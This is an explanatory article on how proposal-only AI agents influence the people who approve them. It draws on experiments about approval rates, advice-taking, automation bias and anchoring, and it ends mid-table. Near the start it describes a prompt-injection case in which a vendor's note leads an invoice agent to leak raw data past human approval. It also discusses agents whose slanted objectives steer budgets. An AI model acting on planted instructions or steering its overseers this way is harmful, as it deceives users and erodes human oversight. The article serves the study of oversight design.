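# How much a proposal-only AI agent still steers the humans who approve it

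## What it means for an agent to propose and a human to approve

A proposal-only AI agent can suggest actions but cannot carry them out until a person approves. The approver may accept, edit or reject each proposal. Companies require this approval for software that sends email, changes code, prepares loans or drafts prescriptions, so that a person makes a decision before the software's output takes effect. The rule gives the approver the final decision, but it doesn't determine how much the agent influences that decision by choosing what to propose and how to present it.

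### From proposal to action

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. The agent gathers information by opening the invoices and reading a note from a vendor, then drafts an action, here an email to the auditor with a file attached. Because sending the file has consequences outside the user's machine, the agent pauses and the software shows a short description of the action, which the user can approve, edit or reject. If the user approves, the system sends the email and the agent continues. If the user rejects the action, the status quo holds, meaning whatever happens without the proposal. Often nothing happens, but a deadline may be missed or a bill left unpaid.

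In this example, planted instructions in the vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into the file. The auditor and the mail tool are both permitted and the file name is unremarkable, so a user who reads only the prompt cannot see the problem. By the time the prompt appears, the agent has already chosen what to read and which of many possible actions to draft, and the approver usually decides only on the last step. The action that runs may also differ from the one the user read, so Hossain and colleagues tie each approval to the exact action on the screen and repeat the check if its details change after review.

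Programmers encounter this loop in coding agents. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which the software blocks some dangerous actions outright, allows low-risk ones and refers the rest to the user. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has five permission settings, ranging from a default that prompts the user before anything dangerous to a mode with no checks, so the same program can be proposal-only or free to act depending on the setting. In finance, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a loan agent that pulls credit records, verifies income and fills in the application, but pauses before each write to the lender's systems.

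In a newer case from medicine, Nolla Health announced in October 2026 that Utah had authorised a pilot in which an AI issues first prescriptions for acne. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes the pilot's stages. For the first 100 patients, two licensed physicians independently review and approve every prescription before it reaches the patient. In the next stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the AI prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. After that, a physician checks a 10% sample each month and every case involving an escalation or a side effect. Only the first stage is proposal-only, because in the later stages a doctor can discover a bad prescription but cannot stop it from going out. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence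 Policy* (2026) runs for twelve months and expressly withholds state endorsement of the technology.

### The case for the rule

Supporters of the rule argue that nothing happens without consent, that a person can stop an error before it does damage, and that someone is answerable for the result. They add that the protection does not depend on knowing why the agent went wrong, because the same person must approve the action whether the cause is a planted instruction or a badly trained objective. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes agents that hold their suggested actions for approval as well suited to high-stakes expert work, where mistakes are serious and the lack of human involvement can have legal consequences. In the early 2010s, Holden Karnofsky, Nick Bostrom and others were already debating how to use a powerful system without letting it act,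 either as a "tool" AI that would only display the plans it had computed or as an "oracle" AI that would only answer questions.

The argument holds for every error the approver can recognise from what is on the screen and has time to look for. The invoice example does not meet both conditions, and much of the evidence on approval concerns how many errors do in practice.

European law relies on the same safeguard. The EU's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 14*) requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when it is wrong. This is a modest requirement, since an overseer who is aware of the bias can still lack the time to check. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that the Act puts the duty on the companies that provide the systems and does too little about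 how design and working context cause the bias. The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amending law, in force since 27 July 2026 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*), extended the deadlines to 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products (Data Protection Report, *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now*, 2026).

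### Levels of autonomy

Feng and colleagues sort agents into five levels by the role left to the user, and approver is one of those roles. They treat the level as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is.

| Level | User's role | How the agent works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on request; may suggest actions but executes none of those until the user approves |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares planning and work; the user can edit the plan or take over at any time |
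| 3 | Consultant | Plans and executes over long stretches, and asks the user for preferences and feedback |
| 4 | Approver | Runs on its own and stops only at obstacles, such as a missing password or a consequential action that needs sign-off |
| 5 | Observer | Runs entirely on its own; the user has a log and an emergency off-switch |

At level 4, the "approver" decides on only some of the agent's actions, and the agent performs the rest unasked. A strictly proposal-only agent needs approval before every action. In that respect it resembles a level 1 agent, even if it plans far better than the person approving its actions. The approver's control is most in doubt when an agent has this combination of high capability and low formal autonomy. Feng and colleagues note a similar problem at the high end of their scale, where a level 4 agent that can do something dangerous after one simple approval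 is almost as risky as a level 5 agent, which needs none.

Hsu and colleagues go further and classify deployments by how people behave. Their scale for financial firms has a tier in which a person approves every material action, but a deployment belongs there only if the approval log shows substantive review, meaning people take time, sometimes edit, and sometimes refuse. If the log shows consistent reflexive acceptance, the deployment moves up to the next tier, in which the agent handles the whole task and asks for help only when unsure, regardless of how the software is configured. This approach seems right, because a permission dialog is evidence that someone could have said no, but only the record of their responses can show whether they were deciding.

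### Steering

Steering is the difference that changing the agent or its proposal makes to the final action, with the approver and the situation held fixed. If y(p) is the final action after proposal p, then replacing p with q steers the outcome by y(q) − y(p). Even a log of careful review is not enough to measure how much the agent influenced the result, because that requires a comparison.

For example, a manager might spend $20,000 a year on maintaining a building but think $50,000 is right. A proposal-only agent drafts the maintenance budget. Its training rewarded it for preventing breakdowns and did not penalize spending, so it favours budgets of at least $80,000. Saying that the agent "wants" $80,000 is shorthand for this tendency. If the manager rejects the draft and does nothing more, spending stays at $20,000.

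Suppose an approver would have signed a spending proposal of 50 if the agent had drafted 50, but the agent drafts 80, and she cuts it to 65 and signs. The higher draft has steered spending up by 15, even though she read the proposal, edited it and had the last word. The size of the agent's effect depends on the baseline. Without an agent, she might have left spending at 20 for another year. Compared with that, the draft of 80 raised spending by 45, but the first 30 of that only brought it to the level she already wanted.

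Steering in this sense isn't always bad. If the boiler really is about to fail and the agent explains this in its draft, 65 may be the better figure by the manager's own standards. The definition covers any influence, whether or not it was honest or useful.

The manager sees only one of the two drafts, so nobody can observe both outcomes for the same decision. Experimenters instead show different proposals to comparable people at random and compare the averages. Opposite effects can cancel out in an average. If a change of wording pushes half the approvers up by 15 and the other half down by 15, its average effect is zero.

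### What approval rates can and cannot measure

The approval rate, the share of proposals that people accept, is the easiest figure for firms to collect, but it is a poor guide to steering. A manager who signs every draft budget has an approval rate of 100% whether the drafts match what she would have chosen or run well above it. An agent can also steer her when the rate is zero. If she rejects a draft of 80 and writes in 60, but would have written 50 without the draft, the agent has raised the budget by 10 through a proposal she turned down.

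In Utah's pilot, the company can move to the next stage only after it meets safety targets, including 95% agreement with physicians, and gets written approval from the state, according to ABC News. High agreement could mean that the AI prescribes what the doctors would have prescribed anyway, or that the doctors approve whatever the AI drafts. If the company measures agreement by having doctors review the AI's drafts, the figure can't distinguish between these explanations. The company could tell them apart by asking some doctors to write their own prescriptions before seeing the AI's.

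The approval rate is more useful when split by kind of proposal. Hossain and colleagues measure both the unsafe approval rate, which is the share of harmful or unauthorised proposals that people approve, and the legitimate approval rate, which is the share of harmless, authorised ones. They use both because an interface could reduce unsafe approvals simply by making people reject everything. In their experiment, 80 volunteers, 20 for each of four interfaces, made 12 decisions each, half on proposals that violated the user's instructions.

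| Interface | Unsafe approval rate | Legitimate approval rate | Gap between the rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 36.7 points |
| Interface that states the action's combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 61.6 points |

Approvals fell from 73% to 55% of all proposals. That drop alone could mean that reviewers became more discerning or just more negative. But the gap between approval rates for good and bad proposals widened, so reviewers became better at telling them apart, though they also rejected a few more good ones. These figures are rough because each interface had 20 people.

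The combined rate is even less useful outside the laboratory, where harmful proposals are presumably much rarer than one in two. If 1 proposal in 100 were unsafe and approvers behaved as they did with the conventional prompt, they would accept 91.3% of all proposals. If they then went from catching fewer than half of the unsafe proposals to catching every one, and changed nothing else, the combined rate would fall by only half a percentage point, to 90.8%.

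The unsafe approval rate does measure one kind of steering. Suppose the person would never have taken the harmful action unprompted, and nothing happens if they reject the proposal. Then the share of such proposals that people approve equals the increase in the chance of harm from making the proposal. But both rates need an answer key that marks each proposal as acceptable or not, and a maintenance budget has none. Figures of 50, 65 and 80 are all lawful and within the manager's powers, so an agent could move her from one to another for years without a single unsafe approval.

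### Formal and real authority

Economists studied this gap between deciding and controlling in human organisations well before AI agents existed. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. Its examples include shareholders with limited control over their board and top executives who often rubber-stamp the projects their divisions propose.

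In their model, a principal, who corresponds to the approver, and an agent can carry out one project or none. The candidate projects initially look identical, and some are bad enough that neither party would choose one at random. The principal investigates and learns what every project is worth with probability E; otherwise she learns nothing. The agent does the same and succeeds with probability e. The principal's favourite project is worth B to her. The agent's favourite is worth αB to her on average, where α, which is above 0 and at most 1, measures how well their interests agree.

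An informed principal picks her own favourite, whatever the agent recommends. If she is uninformed and the agent is informed, the agent recommends its favourite and she approves it. If neither knows anything, nothing happens. The agent therefore decides in effect with probability

(1 − E) × e.

If an approver understands one case in five well enough to choose for herself (E = 0.2), and the agent is informed in nine cases out of ten (e = 0.9), then the agent decides in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of cases. The approver decides in 20%, and in the remaining 8% there is no project. She has the right to refuse in every case. The 72% also measures steering, because replacing the agent with one that is equally well informed but always has a different favourite would change the outcome in exactly those cases.

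This approver, who is neither lazy nor deceived, can do better by approving proposals she cannot assess. Suppose α is 0.5, so that the agent's favourite is worth half as much to her as her own. Before subtracting her effort, approving whatever she cannot assess gives her 0.2B + 0.72 × 0.5B = 0.56B on average, while refusing it gives her 0.2B. If α were 1, she would get 0.92B and lose nothing from the agent's real authority. The amount of control the agent has is therefore separate from how much she loses by it, and even a high degree of control is harmless if the agent's aims match hers.

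This all assumes that an uninformed approver prefers the agent's choice to doing nothing. For a loan form or a routine code change, that is often reasonable. The assumption fails if a bad proposal can do enough damage. Suppose an ordinary proposal brings a gain of 1 and a harmful one a loss of 100. Once about 1 proposal in 100 is harmful, blind approval does more harm than good on average, and an approver who knew this would refuse whatever she could not check. Aghion and Tirole discuss a related exception in a footnote. If one of the possible projects would leave the principal worse off, she can withhold approval until the agent has ruled that project out, provided the agent can supply evidence she can verify and not just an assurance. Her veto then constrains the agent even though she has found out nothing by herself.

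The agent also affects how likely the approver is to be informed. In the model, her benefit from a little more checking is (1 − αe)B, which shrinks as the agent becomes better informed. With α = 0.9, it falls from 0.55B when e is 0.5 to 0.19B when e is 0.9. People therefore have sound reasons to check a good agent less, but the checks they skip would have caught the exceptions. Overload also reduces checking by making each check more burdensome. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the AI safety group Apollo Research, find that humans at the leading AI companies still make the consequential go/no-go decisions. They also argue that the volume and speed of AI output force reviewers either to rubber-stamp the work or to pass the review to more AI agents.

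One part of Aghion and Tirole's model applies less well to software. In the model, an agent works less hard when the principal interferes more, which gives a firm a reason to leave its staff some real authority. How likely an AI agent is to be informed depends largely on its computing budget and the data it can reach, so closer checking need not reduce its initiative.

The model also assumes that the principal learns the value of every project or of none. But the manager with the maintenance budget has partial knowledge. She is somewhat unsure of her estimate of 50, and she is about to read a draft that recommends 80.

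## How far people move toward advice, and why seeing it first matters

Psychologists have studied people in the manager's position for about thirty years, mostly using questions unrelated to budgets or software. Their results roughly predict where she will end up between her own figure of 50 and the draft's 80.

### The judge-adviser experiment

In a judge-adviser system, one person (the judge) decides and another party (the adviser) only recommends. Researchers usually trace the design to Sniezek and Buckley's *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (1995). In the most common version, the judge estimates a number, such as the distance between two cities, then sees the adviser's estimate and gives a final answer. The adviser can be another participant, an expert or an algorithm. Like a proposal-only agent, it can affect the answer only by influencing the judge.

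The weight of advice measures how much of the distance to the adviser's figure the judge covers:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

A judge who ignores the advice scores 0 and one who adopts it scores 1. In the earlier example, the approver would have chosen 50, saw a draft of 80 and signed 65, so the draft's weight was 15/30, or 0.5. The formula is undefined when the advice matches the first estimate. A judge who moves away from the advice gets a negative score, which researchers usually round up to zero.

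Pooled results from 53 articles, covering 346 effects and 17,296 people, give a mean weight of 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.42). At that weight, the manager moves from $50,000 to $50,000 + 0.39 × $30,000 = $61,700. She moves less than halfway to the agent's figure, but the agent still adds $11,700 to the budget.

In these data, what people hear about the adviser best predicts how much weight they give the advice. Age, gender and national culture made no detectable difference, and few of the experiments recorded how confident the adviser sounded. When people know nothing informative about the adviser, the kind of question also matters.

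| Situation | Mean weight | Manager's final figure |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser described as low quality | 0.32 | 59.6 |
| Adviser described in neutral terms | 0.37 | 61.1 |
| Adviser described as high quality | 0.48 | 64.4 |
| Neutral or no description, question with one correct answer | 0.35 | 60.5 |
| Neutral or no description, uncertain or subjective question | 0.55 | 66.5 |

A maintenance budget is partly a forecast of what will break, so the last row may be the closest to her case. The first row suggests that disclaimers have a limited effect, since people who are told an adviser is poor still move about a third of the way toward its figure, nearly as far as they move for an adviser they know nothing about.

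The average of 0.39 is probably somewhat too high. Statistical checks showed the kind of asymmetry that appears when studies with small effects stay unpublished, and rounding negative weights up to zero also raises the average.

*Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022) reanalysed an experiment in which people estimated distances between European capitals, and found that they gave less weight to advice that was very close to their own estimate or very far from it. A draft of 500 would therefore probably move the manager less, in proportion, than a draft of 80. If the weight were the same however far the draft was from the manager's own figure, raising the draft from 80 to 90 would raise the final budget by 0.39 × 10 = 3.9, and an agent could reach any budget by asking for enough.

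Psychologists usually regard a weight of 0.39 as too low, and they call the habit egocentric discounting. Suppose the judge and the adviser make independent errors that average out to zero. If J is the variance of the judge's errors and A is the variance of the adviser's, the most accurate final answer gives the advice a weight of

J / (J + A).

The best weight to put on advice is 0.5 when the judge and adviser are equally accurate, and 0.75 when the adviser's error variance is a third of the judge's. By this standard, people give good advice too little weight.

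The formula assumes an adviser without a slant, but the agent in the example leans toward spending. If its drafts are too high by b on average and the manager does not know this, the best weight falls to J / (J + A + b²). Suppose her own errors and the agent's random errors both have a standard deviation of 10, and its drafts are 30 too high on average. The best weight is then 100 / 1,100, or 0.09. At the usual 0.39, her mean squared error would rise from 100 to about 189, so she would do better to ignore the draft. A manager who knew the size of the slant could subtract it. But the pooled data give little reason to expect people to find the right weight unaided, because the perceived quality of the advice changed the weight people gave it, and its actual accuracy had no separate effect.

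### Declining, adopting and compromising

The weights typically cluster at 0, at 1 and somewhere in between, so a mean weight of 0.39 does not imply that most people move 39% of the way. Himmelstein and Budescu explain this clustering with a two-stage model. The judge first quickly chooses to decline the advice, adopt it or compromise. Only a judge who compromises goes on to the harder task of deciding how far to move. If 35 people in 100 declined the advice, 10 adopted it and the other 55 moved 53% of the way on average, the overall mean would be 0.39, even though 45 of the 100 had done no averaging.

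Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, fitted a model of this kind to more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies. Overall, people compromised most often and fairly rarely adopted the advice in full. The studies varied a lot, and in some of them people declined advice more often than they compromised.

Many approval prompts offer only two buttons, approve and reject, which rules out compromise, the most common response. If the manager can choose any figure, she settles on about 62. If she can choose only between the draft at 80 and the status quo at 20, she approves the draft, because it is 18 away from her revised view and the status quo is 42 away. The agent has then raised the budget by 30 over the 50 she would have chosen alone, instead of by 12. Her original 50 is exactly halfway between the two options, so even a slight move toward the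 advice is enough to make her approve. An edit box lets people compromise again, if they use it.

### Human and AI advisers

Much of this research used human advisers, so the weights would be a poor guide to AI advice if people treated it very differently. Two large meta-analyses from 2025 compare reactions to AI with reactions to humans. Both report results as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

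*AI aversion or appreciation* (2025) covers 442 effects from 163 studies and 82,078 people. People preferred AI (d = 0.27) when they believed it was more capable than humans and saw no need for a decision tailored to the individual. When either condition was not met, they preferred humans (d = −0.50). *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) covers 440 effects on consumers, with 76,142 participants, and reports a mild average aversion to AI (d = −0.21). The aversion shrank over the two decades of research and came close to zero in the most recent years. It was also smaller in more realistic studies.

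The two analyses found different reactions to robots, which drew the most negative reactions in *Not all AI is created equal* but stronger appreciation than disembodied algorithms in *AI aversion or appreciation*. The two conditions for appreciation are more useful for understanding reactions to a software agent that drafts budgets or code changes. An approver meets both if she thinks the agent knows more than she does and sees the task as routine.

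Preferring AI advice is also different from changing an answer because of it. Experiments that directly measure how much weight people give advice suggest that they use algorithmic advice at least as much as human advice. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, cite a mean weight of about 0.45 in one set of experiments on algorithmic advice and 0.54 among family doctors who used AI to assess cancer risk. Himmelstein and Budescu reanalysed the experiments behind the term "algorithm appreciation" and found that the effect arose in the quick first stage of their model, where people were more likely to adopt an algorithm's answer outright than a person's. Those who compromised moved no further toward an algorithm's answer than toward a person's. This matters for approval prompts, where people can adopt an answer outright with one click.

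*Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026) surveys economic experiments from 2020 to 2026 and finds that people sometimes reject useful systems, because they find them opaque or want to keep control, and sometimes rely on poor ones.

### Advice that changed little

Criminal courts offer evidence on algorithmic advice from outside the laboratory. Many American judges see a risk score, a statistical estimate of how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss a court date, before they decide on bail or a sentence. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews this research and concludes that the scores have had at most modest effects on judges' decisions.

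Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a laboratory study in which participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing the algorithm's advice. A meta-analysis of 22 observational studies found small reductions in imprisonment, but more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias. The first randomized field trial (sample size 1,891) had a null result. Judges who saw the score followed its recommendation 70% of the time, but their rates of false alarms and missed reoffenders did not differ significantly from those of judges who didn't see it. Several studies found frequent overrides, and one found that the scores' influence declined over time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see no sign that judges use the scores as a shortcut.

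Doctors also sometimes neglect advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomized trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself.

These results are good evidence that professionals don't defer to every machine recommendation, but weaker evidence about steering. A score can change many individual decisions without changing the error rate, if it improves some and worsens others. Like any approval rate, the 70% figure is limited as a measure of influence, because judges might have made most of those decisions anyway. The tools also differ from current agents. Most risk scores come from simple formulas based on a few recorded facts, such as age and criminal history, and the judge knows things about the defendant that the formula leaves out. An approver often has less information about the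 matter than the agent. A judge must also reach a decision with or without the score, while an approver receives a finished draft that is easier to accept than to replace.

### When the proposal comes first

Calculating the weight of advice requires an estimate that the judge made before seeing the advice. An approver rarely makes one, and instead opens the draft and asks whether it looks right. The log then can't show how far the draft moved her. If the draft budget was 80 and the final budget was 65, the manager may have moved up from 50 or may have thought 65 all along.

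Seeing the advice first also changes the judgment. Sniezek and Buckley's experiment included a condition in which judges received advice before forming their own view. Rader, Soll and Larrick (2015), in *Pushing away from representative advice*, compared seeing the advice first with answering first in five studies. People who saw the advice first adjusted away from it, and fewer of their final answers were close to it than in the group that had answered first.

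*Some Advice on Advice*, the Association for Psychological Science's summary of the research, reports that people who answered before seeing advice were more accurate and less influenced by bad advice. This fits with the push-away effect if people who have no figure of their own start from the adviser's. They tend to make their answer worse by moving away from good advice, and they don't move far enough from bad advice. A manager who opens the draft first asks how much too high 80 is, and might stop at 70. If she had written down 50 beforehand, she would have ended near 62. Advice still improved people's answers in either order.

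Psychologists call the pull of a starting figure "anchoring". Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in 1974, using numbers unrelated to the question. A manager's movement toward a draft budget is harder to interpret because the draft may contain real information. If it does, some of the movement is reasonable learning, and only the excess is bias.

Rosbach and colleagues measured how far AI advice moved 28 pathology experts, most of whom had more than 15 years of experience. Each expert estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Two weeks later, they repeated the task on the same images with an AI's estimate on the screen. The second round resembles approval because the experts saw the AI's figure while forming their answer, and the first round provides the independent estimate that an approval log lacks. In a statistical model of the final answers, the expert's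 earlier estimate had a coefficient of 0.55 and the AI's had 0.44. The experts therefore gave the AI's estimates nearly as much weight as their own earlier ones, although the AI was highly accurate on only about half of the images.

The AI helped on average, reducing the experts' mean error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had no time limit. But the researchers also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the share of tumour cells that a common DNA test needs. In 38 of the 560 aided estimates, about 7%, an expert who had been right alone followed the AI to the wrong side, while in 29 an expert who had been wrong followed it to the correct side. By this threshold alone, the advice caused slightly more errors than it corrected.

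The 7% is a share of all the estimates, including the many in which the AI made no error for the expert to adopt. The share of harmful switches must be higher among cases where the expert was right and the AI was wrong. But nobody repeated the task without the AI, and people who judge the same image twice give somewhat different answers, so the advice may not have caused a few of the switches. For the same reason, the coefficient of 0.44 may include some corrections that the experts would have made on a second look without the advice.

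Half of the estimates had a ten-second countdown. With the countdown, the AI's coefficient rose from 0.41 to 0.48. Harmful switches were no more frequent, but their errors were larger, averaging 27.8 percentage points against 19.4. Laboratory evidence on anchoring does not support a general rule that time pressure strengthens it. Rebholz, Seida and Papenmeier, in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, found no effect of time pressure in four studies with 898 participants, and in two of the studies the anchoring itself disappeared. Their anchors were more or less random numbers, though, and a person in a hurry has more reason to rely on an AI's estimate than on a random number.

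### Wrong advice to doctors

The pathology experts dealt with mistakes the AI made on its own. Other researchers have planted mistakes on purpose, which shows more directly how automation bias works when an expert could have caught the mistake.

*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed a new AI product had produced. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

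| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced group was still wrong in more than half of the cases with a bad suggestion. The effect is far larger than in the pathology study. One likely reason is that the first suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the later ones. An agent that performs well gives its approver the same reason every day. However, the advice in the experiment was simulated, and a deployed system may be wrong much less often than 12 times in 40.

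*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. Half received the recommendations unaltered, while the other half received versions in which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six cases.

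Physicians with the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and those with the flawed ones scored 73.3%, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The first group's leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases and the second group's in 76.1%, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points. Only half of the cases contained errors, so if scores on the other half were unaffected, the reasoning score dropped by an average of about 28 points on the flawed cases.

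This trial comes close to measuring steering, since the only planned difference between the two groups was the content of the advice. The physicians did not have to follow the recommendations, and their training had covered this danger. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether the physicians would have done better without recommendations.

### Writing down an answer first

If part of the problem is that the approver sees the proposal before she has formed a view, she could record her own answer before opening it. Rader and colleagues' experiments support this. The evidence from medicine is less clear, mainly because an approver who resists bad advice tends to resist good advice too.

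Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tested whether it matters if doctors see AI advice before or after answering. They ran a randomized trial with 70 American doctors and a customised version of GPT-4. One group could use the AI's assessment from the start. The other group first answered with conventional resources, then gave the AI their answers, read its opinion and decided whether to revise. Doctors who saw the AI first scored 85% and those who answered first scored 82%, against 75% for conventional resources alone. The 3-point difference was not statistically significant, but doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, which was significant.

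The AI alone scored close to 90%, which was better than the doctors it advised. With a better adviser, a rule that protects a person's first opinion usually protects a worse answer. The trial included no deliberately wrong advice, so it did not test the rule's intended benefit. Even so, in 8% of cases, doctors who answered first scored lower on the diagnosis and next steps after consulting the AI.

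People sometimes fail to correct their mistakes even after seeing the right answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered 736 dermatology questions, then saw the answer of an AI system called CORA with its sources, and could revise. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. In 61 of the 171 cases where the physician had been wrong and CORA was right, the physician did not adopt the correct answer. In 17 of the 48 cases where the physician had been right and CORA was wrong, the physician abandoned the right answer. Physicians therefore adopted right advice and resisted wrong advice about 64% of the time each.

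Physicians who had recorded a correct answer were much more likely to abandon it when CORA's wrong advice seemed to be supported by its sources. They kept their answer 92% of the time when they saw no support for the advice, but only 35% of the time when they thought at least one source supported it. These percentages come from only 25 and 23 cases, and the physicians judged the support themselves, so doubt about their own answer may have made the sources seem more supportive. All the physicians answered before seeing CORA's advice, so the study has no comparison with physicians who saw the advice first.

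A more thorough version of the remedy keeps the human and AI judgments separate, so nobody has to weigh advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studied a procedure in which a person and an AI answer independently. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who also works without AI advice, breaks the tie. The study compared this with the usual arrangement, in which one person receives the AI's advice and decides, using more than 41,000 human decisions from ten datasets, including ones on skin cancer, fake videos and rearrest. The independent procedure was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall.

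The independent procedure's gain came from cases where the person was wrong and the AI was right. People who received correct advice against their own judgment adopted it only 34% of the time, while the independent tiebreaker sided with the correct AI 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, people with advice did better, rejecting it in 80% of disagreements, while the tiebreaker rejected it in only 47%. The independent procedure was 10.4 percentage points more accurate when the AI was right and 11.9 points less accurate when it was wrong. It was more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time.

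That average weights all errors equally. On the same figures, the gains come to about 8.0 points (0.77 × 10.4) and the losses to about 2.7 (0.23 × 11.9). The advantage would therefore disappear if errors were about three times as harmful when the AI was wrong as when it was right. The difference could easily be that large for an agent that can delete records or send money.

The tiebreaker did poorly when the AI was wrong because people and AI tended to make the same mistakes on hard cases. An agent that follows instructions planted in an invoice makes a different kind of mistake that a person starting from the original request has no reason to make. Independent judgment might work better against such errors than Berger and colleagues' figures suggest, though their datasets don't test this.

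The person seeking advice can also anchor the adviser. In *What's Accessible Is Expressible*, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) argue that people who think a question through before seeking advice are more likely to tell the adviser their opinion. In *The inclusion of anchors when seeking advice* (2024), the same researchers show that averaging the two estimates then helps less, because they share errors. Everett and colleagues saw this anchoring in their AI. The doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the system, whose instructions told it to analyse the case independently before considering them. In a sample of these cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it had not seen the doctor's answers. Approvers should therefore record their first answer where the agent cannot read it, or the agent's proposal may repeat the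 approver's own view with added authority.

The timing of the extra work also matters. In an experiment reported in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked what they believed were an AI's suggested readings of emissions figures from company reports. Some had to supply the correct value whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong. This requirement made people less engaged and more likely to accept wrong suggestions. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect, and people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. A form that demands an explanation only for rejections likewise makes disagreeing more work than agreeing. Writing an answer before the proposal appears takes the same effort whether the approver later agrees or not.

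That effort is still considerable. A manager can jot down a budget in seconds, but a programmer who must write a change before reviewing the agent's version loses most of the benefit of using an agent. She can instead record something smaller, such as which files should change. A company can also ask for full first answers on only a random sample of proposals, the same check that would make the Utah pilot's agreement figure informative. The sample would not protect approvers from the agent's influence on the remaining proposals, but it would provide the initial estimates needed to calculate how much weight they give the agent.

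## How sure the agent sounds

An agent can change how much weight its draft receives by sounding more or less sure, without changing the draft itself. The manager has more reason to move toward the proposed budget of 80 if the agent calls it "95% certain" than if it calls it "a rough estimate". How good that reason is depends on the agent's calibration, which is how closely its stated confidence matches how often it is right.

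### Confidence as a sign of competence

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked college students to compare two fictional financial advisers, who judged how likely each of several stocks was to rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, and the other was overconfident and might say 80% where the first said 65%. According to Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, both advisers leaned the same way on every stock and were right on 18 of the 24. In all three experiments, the students still tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. They thought this adviser knew more and, in one experiment, had also made more correct calls. Price and Stone use the term "confidence heuristic" for the assumption that a more confident adviser is more knowledgeable and more often right.

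That assumption is sensible if advisers sound more confident when they have better information. An earlier judge-adviser experiment compared five possible influences on whether a judge adopted an expert's answer: the judge's trust, the adviser's confidence, the adviser's accuracy, any previous relationship between them, and the judge's power to set the adviser's pay. When the researchers considered all five together, only confidence was a significant predictor. But the advisers in such experiments chose how confident to sound, and Sah and colleagues note that their confidence often rose with their accuracy, so the judges may have been right to follow it.

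The heuristic also has limits. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (Palmeira and Heath, 2025) finds that people inclined to reflect see moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation allows high certainty.

### What feedback changes

Sah and colleagues varied advisers' confidence and accuracy separately. Participants guessed strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs, saw an adviser's estimate and could then revise their own. The researchers told them that the adviser had seen a full-body picture. Some advisers stated about 95% confidence and others about 30%. At each level, some advisers were always right and others always wrong while participants were judging them.

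In the first experiment, 184 people learned the true weight after each of these photographs. They rated the credibility of confident advisers who were wrong at 2.23 out of 5, compared with 2.84 for advisers who were just as wrong but less sure. The second experiment, with 377 people, varied whether participants could find out how accurate the adviser was.

| Feedback on the adviser's accuracy | Weight of advice, confident adviser | Weight of advice, unsure adviser |
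|---|---|---|
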